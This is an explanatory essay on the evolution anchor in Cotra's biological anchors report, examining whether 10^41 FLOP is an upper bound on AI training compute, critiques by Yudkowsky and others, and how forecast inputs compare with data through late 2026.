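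A commenter on Erdil's post replied that many parallel attempts are worth much less than a single attempt that runs for longer. With several hard steps, a planet that completes one of them can't pass its progress to another planet that is stuck, whereas a longer run can build on every success. Erdil agreed, and used the hard-steps model to calculate the difference. If the chance of success grows as T^N, running evolution *k* times longer makes success k^N times as likely. Raising the chance from 10^-20 to roughly even odds therefore requires:

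k^N = 10^20, so k = 10^(20/N)

The correction is 20/N orders of magnitude, assuming that computation rises in proportion to time.

| Hard steps (N) | Extra time needed | Cotra's 10^41 FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 times | 10^51 |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 |

Erdil took Hanson's estimate of N to be around 10 and concluded that the correction might be only a factor of 100, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. It would raise his own energy ceiling from 10^45 to 10^47 FLOP. But with the 2.4 hard steps that Graham and colleagues suggest, the correction is more than eight orders of magnitude. A longer future for life on Earth implies fewer hard steps, and if the chance per planet stays at 10^-20, each step must have been less likely.

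The formula also assumes that the steps are about equally hard. Suppose there are two steps, one that would typically take 100 planet lifetimes and another that would take 10^18. The chance of both happening on one planet is still about 10^-20, but a single run would need about 10^18 planet lifetimes to complete them, compared with 10^10 if they were equally hard. The correction of 20/N orders of magnitude is therefore close to the smallest possible under the model. We can't work out how much larger it should be from the dates of past steps, because we can't infer from them how hard each step was.

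A more basic problem is that 10^-20 comes from a model of aliens that nobody has observed. Erdil recognised that the chance could be arbitrarily small in an infinite universe, in which case no formula of this kind limits the correction. With Shulman and Bostrom's chance of one in 10^1000, even ten equally hard steps would add 100 orders of magnitude. Extra time also wouldn't help a planet where evolution had reached a dead end, such as the wrong kind of nervous system. A developer who reached one would have to notice the problem and start again with a different design.

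Erdil's calculation covers all of evolution, but Cotra's count begins with the first neurons. Shulman points out that AI developers already have computers and don't need to invent multicellular life. If the unlikely event was the origin of life, it is no reason to raise the estimate of the compute needed to find a brain. The correction should count only luck in the design of the first nervous systems or in evolution after they appeared.

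If five hard steps were scattered over 5.5 billion years, we would expect only about half a step in the last 600 million. If no hard step occurred in that period and the first nervous systems were not unusual, the estimate of 10^41 FLOP needs no correction. If there was a single hard step, extending the run would help no more than adding planets. A one-in-10,000 accident in the evolution of the brain would raise the estimate to about 10^45 FLOP, and a rarer accident would raise it further.

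## Judging whether the figure is an upper bound

Even an accurate count of evolution's computation covers only what one process used. To treat it as an upper bound on what AI developers will need, a forecaster has to assume that human designs and training methods get at least as much intelligence out of each operation as natural selection did. Critics of the evolution estimate have questioned both whether this assumption is true and whether the bound would be useful for forecasting.

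### The efficiency premise

Cotra built her evolution hypothesis on a slightly different premise, that developers' architectures and optimisation algorithms are "about as efficient as natural selection". If they are exactly as efficient, training should take about 10^41 FLOP. That figure is an upper bound if they are more efficient, and too low if they are less efficient.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the premise also requires researchers to be able to find good algorithms for a given amount of computation soon after that much becomes available. They will then match biology when they reach the amount of computation it used, or earlier if biology didn't use the best algorithm available. Kosoy added the proviso that evolution must not have been able to discover kinds of algorithm that people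 can't.

Rerunning evolution could take far more than 10^41 FLOP, because developers would also have to simulate a world and might need a good deal of luck. A forecaster who defends 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound therefore needs some reason to think that engineers can do better than copy nature.

Cotra argued from the record of machine learning that developers are more efficient than natural selection. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. At 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, animal brains together perform that much computation in about a thirtieth of a second. If developers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been only as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny creatures resembling jellyfish. Training Grok 4 also took less computation than three minutes of evolution, yet Alexander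 wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that AI systems were completing tasks that take people hours.

This is good evidence that some abilities take much less computation to train than they took to evolve, but weaker evidence about general intelligence. AlphaStar plays one game and began by imitating human players. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they start with much of what evolution and culture had already produced. Developers have this text, so it does reduce the computation they need, but the reduction may not extend to abilities that people can't convey in writing.

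Yudkowsky's essay offers a counterexample. In it, an imaginary Moravec argues that evolution is stupid, so engineers with as much computing power as a brain should soon work out how to use it. Yudkowsky answers that, by this logic, existing supercomputers ought to be better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. He is discussing the computation needed to run a mind, while Cotra is estimating what it takes to find one, so they could both be right. But the real Moravec's estimate shows that a biological figure can fail as a limit. He estimated that the human brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s without anyone producing human-level AI. The evolution figure is safer because it includes the computation needed to search for a design as well as to run it.

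### Ceiling, soft bound or central estimate

People use 10^41 FLOP in three ways, often without distinguishing them. As a hard ceiling, it is an amount that would certainly be enough. As a soft upper bound, it would probably be enough. As a central estimate, it is the median requirement for someone who already accepts the evolution hypothesis.

Cotra's use of the number is closest to a central estimate. She doubted that evolution was the best biological guide to training compute, but tried to work out what she would expect if it were, and centred a very broad distribution on 10^41 FLOP. Anyone who fully accepts the hypothesis should therefore think that 10^41 FLOP is about as likely to be too little as too much.

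The evolution anchor's median, 10^41 FLOP, becomes a soft upper bound only when the other hypotheses are taken into account. Cotra gave a combined probability of 80% to the five anchors with lower medians, 10% to the evolution anchor, and 10% to training taking more compute than any of them predicts. Her 90% confidence that the evolution anchor "or something cheaper" would work therefore covers the whole evolution distribution, including the half above 10^41 FLOP. Her probability that 10^41 FLOP would be enough is closer to 85%, which is the 80% for the lower anchors plus half of the 10% for evolution. It is probably a little lower, since the lower anchors also have some probability above 10^41 FLOP.

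Her report doesn't support treating the figure as a strict upper bound. She thought a reader could defend a 25% chance that training would take more compute than the evolution anchor predicts, but she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

10^41 was also not her best guess at what a well-designed rerun of evolution would take. She had raised the lifetime anchor by three orders of magnitude from the raw biological count, but she left the evolution anchor where it was, even though she believed engineers could easily improve on natural selection. She did this partly to make up for things her count left out. She was also concerned that lowering the evolution anchor by several orders of magnitude would put it below the long-horizon neural network anchor, whose median is 10^38 FLOP. That would be odd, because the evolution hypothesis assumes training methods less efficient than the ones developers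 already use. And she expected some machine learning researchers to argue that even evolution's total compute would be far too little, so she wanted the distribution to give that view substantial weight.

Her own doubts were in the opposite direction. The hypothesis implies that human-designed methods save almost no compute, which she found hard to reconcile with what machine learning had already achieved.

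Alexander went further in *Biological Anchors* (2022), his summary of the report for general readers. He suggested that evolution's total was surely irrelevant "except as an extreme upper bound", and doubted that human intelligence had required the evolution of all of Australia's marsupials.

### How much engineers could save

Shulman and Bostrom listed many reasons why natural selection is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Intelligence has disadvantages, such as a higher demand for energy and a longer childhood, that can outweigh the benefits of cleverer behaviour. In a very dangerous environment, most animals die before the benefits of being able to learn can make up for the disadvantages. When selection for intelligence is weak, a helpful mutation spreads slowly, which delays any later improvement that depends on it.

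A species can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a much better design exists. An engineer could notice this and widen the search, or set gradually harder intelligence tests so that there was always a small improvement to reward. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have reliably been lethal, and does not use the fact that similar mutations often have similar effects.

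Cotra added two more inefficiencies. The size of an animal population depends on how many individuals a habitat can support, which is probably far more than a search for intelligence needs. An animal's reproductive success is a noisy measure of its abilities, since a clever animal may die in a flood. Developers could design tests that measure the abilities they want with much less noise. The two savings partly depend on each other, because chance has a larger effect on which genes spread in a small population. A developer who shrinks the population therefore needs less noisy tests.

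Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could avoid such inefficiencies fairly easily, but had no good way to estimate the benefit. They wrote that the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Subtracting 5 from Cotra's total leaves 10^36 FLOP, and subtracting 10 leaves 10^31, the same as her median for the short-horizon neural network. Subtracting 25 leaves 10^16, far too little to train a human brain, which by her estimate performs that many in ten seconds.

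The largest saving, 25 orders of magnitude, makes more sense with Shulman and Bostrom's own numbers. The top of their range implies a total of about 3 × 10^51 FLOP, so the saving would leave 3 × 10^26, slightly less than was used to train Grok 4. Savings that large are therefore plausible only if evolution used vastly more computation than Cotra thought. A forecaster who starts from 10^41 FLOP would need a special reason to subtract more than about 17 orders of magnitude, because subtracting 17 already leaves only the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs between birth and adulthood.

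### Gradient descent and mutation

Developers have already replaced blind variation with gradient descent, which uses more information. For each of a neural network's parameters, a computer calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's error, and by how much. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the calculation. Calculating these effects for all the parameters takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once.

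A mutation is a step in a random direction. An animal's reproductive success is a single result for the whole animal and doesn't show which genes helped. To measure by trial and error how each parameter affects a neural network's performance, a developer would have to change one parameter at a time and rerun the network after each change. The neural network anchors assume a typical model of about 3 × 10^14 parameters, so a single training step would take about 3 × 10^14 extra runs.

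Gradient descent's practical advantage over evolution is smaller than this suggests. Evolutionary algorithms change many parameters at once and don't need exact gradients, and researchers have used them to train networks on some complex tasks about as well as gradient descent does. Natural selection also worked on genomes, which are far too small to specify individual synapses, so it had far fewer things to adjust than a brain has synapses.

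Gradient descent also does only part of what evolution did. It works when small changes to the parameters have smooth effects on the error, and it usually adjusts a network whose architecture people have already chosen. Evolution had to find the brain's architecture and its learning rules. Developers can borrow ideas from neuroscience and run experiments to find good architectures, but the efficiency of gradient descent doesn't show how hard that search will be.

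### Yudkowsky's case against the estimate

Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had used far more computation than a competent designer would need, but he thought this made the figure useless for forecasting. He argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary conversation that runs from 1988 to 2020. In it he debates Moravec, then an unnamed person on the internet, and finally a character who represents Open Philanthropy.

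He tells Moravec that when AI arrives depends on three things: the available computing power, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third, so their careful work on computing power can't tell them the date.

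In Yudkowsky's account, a person on the internet in about 2006 adds up all the computation done by brains before modern humans and gets 10^43 operations, though Yudkowsky says he has forgotten the exact figure. This is a hundred times Cotra's estimate, and the person concludes that AI won't arrive soon.

Yudkowsky replies that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they will use computation in completely different ways too, and that people don't see that this comparison is just as absurd only because they don't yet know enough about how minds use computation. In his view, counting the computation used to invent brains, instead of to run one, doesn't fix the problem, because AI researchers will search differently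 from evolution.

In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander made a similar point with an imagined Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too, once people can build them as large as the Moon. Ships had been getting larger for centuries, but their size wasn't what kept them out of space.

Computation is more closely connected with ability than energy is, which weakens the comparison with energy. Karnofsky replied that he would take an estimate based on power seriously if AI systems reliably improved as they used more of it, if they had shown insect-like abilities while using about as much power as an insect, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation came much closer to meeting these conditions. He also saw more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's computational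 efficiency than its energy efficiency. If he is right, the fact that aircraft use far more energy than a butterfly is only weak evidence against the efficiency premise.

### A predictable overestimate

Yudkowsky also argues that anyone could have seen in 2006 that 10^43 was too high. He says he dismissed it as absurdly large at the time, even though he did not know that gradient descent would become the standard method. Repeating evolution appealed to people mainly because it did not require knowing how to design a mind. Since researchers rarely lose knowledge and have strong reasons to look for methods that need less compute, he thought they were bound to find one. He concludes that it was a mistake to treat 10^43 as a median, as likely to be too low as too high.

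For readers who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests imagining a scale that runs from the computation evolution used to invent brains down to the computation needed to run one. Someone in 1960 with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker way to create AI than a huge evolutionary tournament between programs, using 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky says that gradient descent has since moved the requirement ten orders of magnitude down the scale, and he expects further discoveries to lower it more.

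A saving of ten orders of magnitude would reduce 10^43 to 10^33, which is close to several of Cotra's medians. But nobody has measured this saving. It is the difference between an estimate of the compute evolution used and an estimate of what a brain-sized network would need, and Yudkowsky rejects both estimates elsewhere in the essay. The claim that training would need less compute than evolution used is much better supported than the claim that it would need ten orders of magnitude less.

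Open Philanthropy's character then asks whether the calculation at least provides a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the proposed method would work at all. He suspected that a GPT model enlarged to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of 2021 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Later language models went far beyond GPT-3, though developers also changed how they trained them. His example failed, but he is still right that an amount of computation is an upper bound only if somebody has a method that can use it.

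The character objects that if the method might never work, the requirement could be higher than the estimate, and asks how Yudkowsky can then be sure that the estimate is too high. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that." He maintains that the biological calculation gives very little information about when AI will arrive, but thinks, for other reasons, that the forecast is too late.

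This concession matters for the evolution figure because an estimate known to be too high is an upper bound. Adam Shimi, commenting on the essay, thought Yudkowsky would accept evolution as an upper bound on the optimisation people need to do, and that the remaining difficulty was to express that optimisation as an amount of computation.

### Whether a bound is informative

Karnofsky had already defended Cotra's method as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" timelines, and wrote that he agreed with most of the weaknesses people had pointed out. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he said it was reasonable to object to 10^43 as a median, but not to call the figure irrelevant. He believed people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution had. He didn't expect the exact GPT design to produce transformative AI, but he thought something similar had a good chance, given enough computation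 and decades of further work.

This is a good answer to the charge of predictable overestimation, at least for the evolution anchor. If researchers keep finding methods that need less compute, the true requirement will fall further below 10^41, which is consistent with an upper bound. The answer is less complete for the forecast as a whole. Alexander notes in *Biological Anchors* that Cotra considered reasons her dates might be too late or too early, and settled on using them as a central estimate. Yudkowsky could fairly object to a central estimate that left out discoveries he thought were predictable.

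The other objection is that the figure gives almost no information about timing. Whether treating it as an upper bound answers this objection depends on what someone believed beforehand. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought such estimates were mainly useful for persuading people who expect AI in 2100 or later. These people tend to treat the biological figures as lower bounds on the compute AI requires, and the report gives them reasons to treat them as soft upper bounds instead. Someone who already expects AI within a decade learns little from a limit so far above any existing training run.

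An upper bound can change a forecast even if no training run reaches it. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the requirement lies somewhere between 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known training run, and 10^41. Spreading the probability evenly over those 14.3 orders of magnitude gives each one about 7%. If the upper limit were 10^61 instead, each would get about 3%. Lowering the limit from 10^61 to 10^41 therefore more than doubles the chance that the next tenfold increase in computation will be enough.

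The result of this calculation, however, depends mostly on the even spread, which treats a method that needs 10^28 FLOP as no less likely than one that needs 10^40, merely because both need less compute than evolution. Yudkowsky would reject that step, since he thinks the first successful method will have little in common with evolution. Karnofsky's defence therefore answers the claim that the figure is irrelevant, but only for someone who thinks that the compute a crude method needs is evidence of how much a better one needs. Even then, 10^41 FLOP is a limit on computation, and turning it into a date requires other forecasts.

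### Deep learning as evidence

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who has written about the efficiency of the brain, objected to the evolution anchor on different grounds. He argued that a good theory of AI progress should account for the progress so far. A theory based on all the computation in evolutionary history would not have led anyone to expect deep learning to succeed when it did, so he considered it too improbable to include and thought its inclusion seriously undermined Cotra's report. He preferred a simpler theory that AI acquires an ability once developers can use about as much computation as it takes to train a part of the brain that does something similar.

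Erdil replied that evolution's total was an upper bound on how much computation AI might need, and that nobody was proposing it as the central estimate. Such a bound doesn't imply that every useful system will need a lot of compute. He also questioned the strength of Cannell's evidence. Training compute had grown by six or seven orders of magnitude in ten years, and Erdil didn't think the resulting improvements did much to rule out a requirement of around 10^40 FLOP for general intelligence.

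Cannell's argument and Cotra's own comparison with AlphaStar are both effective against the evolution hypothesis as Cotra defined it. But Cotra used the comparison to argue that the amount of compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would probably be enough. The success of deep learning makes it more plausible that 10^41 FLOP is an upper bound on the compute required, though less plausible that it is a good estimate.

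Erdil's distinction protects the figure from Cannell's objection but makes it very hard to test. An upper bound of 10^41 is compatible with both the success and the failure of systems trained with much less compute. Only a training run of that size could refute it directly, and no developer can carry one out.

### How the bound could fail

Correcting some errors would only raise the estimate. Evolution may have used more computation than Cotra estimated, for example because neurons perform more of it than she assumed. Developers may also need extra computation to simulate elaborate environments, or to make up for luck in the evolution of the brain. A forecaster can allow for these possibilities by adding orders of magnitude to the estimate.

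Mark Xu, in another comment on Yudkowsky's essay, suggested that each algorithm has a range in which more computation improves its results, and that the gains shrink sharply above that range. Progress continues because researchers find new algorithms with higher ranges. If they stopped finding such algorithms, developers could use 10^41 FLOP and still not have a general intelligence.

Cotra considered a version of this problem in which a network could be generally intelligent with the right parameters, but there are so many bad local optima that gradient descent would almost never find them. *A review of the bio anchors report* raises another possibility, that the right parameters might not exist in any network developers know how to specify. Either problem would violate Kosoy's proviso, because evolution would have found something that people's methods could not.

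Cotra replied that 10^41 FLOP would be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, on much more data than current trends suggest it would need. She doubted that even experts could be confident that such a run would fail, since most of them had never considered anything on that scale. But the same lack of experience also makes it hard to be confident that the run would succeed.

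Nobody can do a training run that large, so any warning that the bound is wrong would have to come from much smaller runs. If models stopped gaining important abilities as developers increased training compute, and years of work on new methods didn't restart progress, that would be evidence against the bound. A slowdown in one kind of model would be much weaker evidence, because the premise is only that researchers find some method at least as efficient as natural selection.

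## Turning the figure into a date, and how the forecast has fared

A forecaster who accepts 10^41 FLOP, whether as an estimate or as a bound, has to work out when anyone could afford it. At the price Cotra expected for 2025, it would cost about 2.5 × 10^23 dollars, roughly two billion times the world's annual output. Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms would have to close the gap. Cotra forecast all three up to 2100, and six years of data are now available to compare with the beginning of her forecast.

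### The weight on each anchor

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. This is her probability that the minimum computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods is about what the anchor predicts. The table shows her weights for all six anchors, how fast she expected better algorithms to reduce each requirement, and the largest reduction she allowed by 2100.

| Anchor | Weight | Years for the requirement to halve | Largest reduction by 2100 |
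|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 3.5 | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 3 | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 2 | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 2 | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 2 | 100,000-fold |
| More than any anchor predicts | 10% | – | – |

Cotra thought the medium horizon was most likely. A model that gets feedback after hours or days could probably learn more valuable tasks than one that gets it after seconds, and she expected developers to find ways to avoid waiting months for each result. She gave the short horizon 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might take up most of the training compute. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% because models learned much less efficiently than people.

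Epoch AI's visual guide to the report puts 15% on the short horizon and 20% on the long one, but Cotra's own text reverses these two figures. Both put 10% on the evolution anchor.

The last row limits Cotra's forecast to at most 90%, however cheap computing becomes. She assumed that nobody would develop transformative AI this century if training takes more computation than the evolution anchor predicts.

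### Prices, budgets and algorithms

The computation that a developer can afford in a given year is a simple product:

affordable FLOP = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

The chance that a transformative model is affordable in a given year is the probability that training it, after any reduction from better algorithms, takes no more compute than a developer could buy that year. *Transformative AI and Compute*, which explains this part of Cotra's model, describes price, spending and algorithmic progress as curves that are exponential at first and later level off.

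Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. She expected the improvement to stop after about six orders of magnitude, half as many as in the previous sixty years.

To project spending, she started from AlphaStar, whose final training run cost about $1 million. She expected the most expensive run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and that cost to then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took around 0.5% of American GDP for about four years, and she thought AI would be worth more than either.

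Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than training the original had, which meant the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, because researchers had been working directly on that narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could measure progress on a transformative model that didn't exist yet.

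Her combined forecast in *Biological Anchors* was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 and thought other reasonable assumptions could move it anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

### A worked example

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the time needed to reach a target is:

years = orders of magnitude to cover / log10(yearly growth factor)

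The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, 18 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander gives a yearly growth rate of 3.6-fold, which he attributes to Cotra's forecast and a later version of it, and one of 10.7-fold, which comes from Epoch AI's data and projections. The first rate is about 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, so closing the gap takes 32 years and gives a date of 2052. The second is about 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, so it takes 17 or 18 years and gives 2037 or 2038.

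| Anchor | Orders of magnitude above 10^23 | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 8 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10.5 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 11.5 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 18 | 2052 | 2037 |

The evolution anchor's date in the slower column matches Cotra's overall median of 2052 only by coincidence. In her model, the probability reaches 50% by 2052 mainly because the anchors that require less compute have become affordable, while the evolution anchor is still far too expensive.

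The 3.6 is also hard to derive from her inputs. After 2025, she assumes that prices improve 1.32-fold a year, spending grows 1.41-fold and the evolution requirement falls 1.41-fold, which multiply to about 2.6. Growth before 2025 is much faster because she expected spending to rise a thousandfold in five years. If we start from her 2025 figures and continue at 2.6-fold a year with no limits, we reach the evolution anchor in about 2057.

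### Why growth can't stay constant

According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra's curve for the evolution anchor alone doesn't reach 50% until about 2090, and then stays there. The difference between 2057 and 2090 comes from the limits she put on each input.

Those limits allow a total increase of 18.3 orders of magnitude, barely more than the 18 needed, and part of it comes only at the end of the century. Her forecast for 2025 was $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which covers the first 3.6 orders of magnitude. Prices can then improve to 10^24 FLOP per dollar, which adds 6.4. One per cent of American GDP was about $200 billion when she wrote, and at 3% growth a year it reaches about $2 trillion by 2100. Raising spending from $1 billion to that level adds 3.3. Algorithms contribute at most 5.

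Faster growth doesn't bring the date forward much while the limits stay in place. If chips and algorithms improved overnight by as much as Cotra ever allowed, the evolution anchor would take 10^36 FLOP at 10^24 FLOP per dollar, or $1 trillion. One per cent of American GDP wouldn't reach that until about 2075. The constant-growth calculation gave 2037, so for this anchor the limits matter more than the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth.

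The limits are guesses, and they may depend on one another. A commenter on *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* suspected that part of the fall in computing prices had come from rising investment. If so, price improvements could slow from about 2040, once spending stopped growing so fast. The commenter also noted that since 2010 a dollar had bought only about 18% more memory each year, well below the 32% needed to double every two and a half years.

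Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, from 2022, extends the trend in training compute without separating prices from budgets, and leaves out algorithmic progress. Training compute had been doubling every six months, which can't continue for long because spending would outgrow the economy. The projection therefore assumes that growth slows to a doubling about every 20 months, with the changeover centred 8 to 18 years ahead. It reaches the evolution anchor in about May 2072, with a range from 2057 to 2089. Cotra's model gives a similar result under different assumptions. It relies on algorithms for five orders of magnitude and stops most of the growth before 2100, whereas Epoch AI lets hardware growth continue indefinitely.

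### Hobbhahn's cut and nostalgebraist's objection

The evolution anchor has a weight of 10% and reaches a probability of only about 50% by 2100, so it contributes about 5 percentage points to the overall forecast by that year. It contributes even less by 2052.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, would cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%, because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. Ahuja and Schmidt include his proposal among the critiques they collected in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*. If the seven percentage points went to the five anchors that require less compute, in proportion to their weights, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 would rise from 78% to about 81%, and the median date would be two or three years earlier.

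The effect of cutting the evolution anchor depends on where its weight goes. Someone who doubts that 10^41 FLOP would be enough might move its seven points to "more than any anchor predicts". The chance by 2100 would then fall to just under 75%. Either way, the change is small compared with the decades by which growth rates can shift the forecast. Alexander found that even keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result.

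The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the anchors were irrelevant and that the whole model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law originally described the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, but people often use the name for the falling price of computing in general. If that price keeps falling exponentially, someone will eventually be able to afford any fixed amount of computing, including enough to simulate hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

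With Cotra's inputs, this is largely right about the evolution anchor. Suppose chips stopped improving in 2025 while spending and algorithms continued as she forecast. By 2100, $2 trillion would buy 8 × 10^29 FLOP, about a millionth of the 10^36 that the evolution anchor would still require. Even the medium-horizon anchor would cost about 40 times that budget, though the short-horizon anchor would be affordable.

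The objection is weaker if "Moore's law" refers to transistors. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down how Cotra thought computing might become 144 times cheaper in about twenty years. More efficient transistors would account for a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning for a factor of 6. The other factor of 8 would come from spreading research costs over longer production runs, lower profit margins and economies of scale. But her explanation covers just over two orders of magnitude, and the evolution anchor requires six.

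Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that a model can still be useful for working out what follows from them. He also thought AI was on course to arrive before Moore's law broke down. These are good defences of the overall forecast, in which the anchors that require less compute get most of the weight, but they don't support the evolution anchor's date, which depends on chips continuing to improve for most of the century.

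### Checking the inputs

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040 and gave it about a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. Two years earlier, 2040 had been the earliest median she considered plausible.

That year, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted several of the quantities in Cotra's model as part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Their median forecast was that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had expected $1 billion in 2025. At Cotra's price for compute, $35 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, far less than developers were using by then.

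*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' answers with Cotra's inputs. Their median forecasts implied that spending on the most expensive training run would double every 8.4 years, whereas Cotra had assumed every two. At the superforecasters' pace, no run would cost $1 billion until about 2065.

Cotra's forecast of physical computation for 2025 was close. Her inputs imply that the largest training run would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4, which xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's projection, made two years after hers, was 8 × 10^25, with a range that ended below 1.4 × 10^26. Cotra's figure combines forecasts of price and spending, so errors in the two could have partly cancelled out.

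In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and Epoch's projections for the next few years. Alexander describes the results in his February 2026 retrospective and applies most of them to Cotra's forecast too. He judges both forecasts close on spending and prices. Neither included the length of training runs, which developers had been increasing. Both assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, far below the measured rate of about 200%.

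The forecast fell short mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. It assumed algorithms would improve 1.3-fold, but they improved 3-fold. Dividing the forecast 3.6-fold growth in effective compute by 1.3 leaves about 2.8-fold growth in physical compute, compared with a measured 3.6-fold. (The two 3.6 figures match by chance.) Counted in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030.

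Some of the error came from Cotra's source and some from her adjustment to it. Hernandez and Brown's figure, a halving every 16 months, means 1.7-fold progress a year, so using it unchanged would have closed only about a third of the gap. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task, matching a 2012 image classifier, which was already easy. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold and is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

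nostalgebraist had noticed this weakness, but only in passing. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other main components of her model, and nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Hobbhahn guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, although he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used a single value for inputs such as the rate at which prices fall. If she had given these a range, the chance of early dates would have been higher. As it was, her model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as soon as the typical forecast of early 2026.

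More recent estimates agree on a rate of about three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three: Epoch AI's estimate that the training requirement halves every eight months, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a calculation from the prices of AI models, which gives about threefold. That calculation comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses only open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the falling price of hardware. It measures the fall in the price of getting a given performance from a model, so it may not match the fall in training requirements exactly.

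If the threefold yearly rate has held since mid-2020, algorithms have already become about a thousand times more efficient. That is the entire improvement Cotra allowed the medium-horizon anchor by 2100, and ten times what she allowed the short-horizon one. At the same rate, algorithms would reach her 100,000-fold limit for evolution in about 2031. As she warned, progress on existing tasks may not carry over fully to a transformative model, but her limits now look too low for at least some of the anchors.

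### Training runs in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. This is faster than the 3.6-fold growth in Crox's comparison, which included projections of future years. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, compared with the 32% Cotra assumed. However, it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips came into use.

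If spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion in 2025, it would reach Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP by about 2030, rather than in the early 2040s as she forecast. Such rapid growth would therefore have to slow sooner.

There are already signs of a slowdown. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The compute used in training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if developers give the runs a larger share of the chips or let them run longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It suggests that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers use more chips to compensate.

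In the middle of 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest known. If the record had grown fivefold in that year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers may have done larger runs that outsiders have been unable to measure. Smaller runs have become more common, however. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

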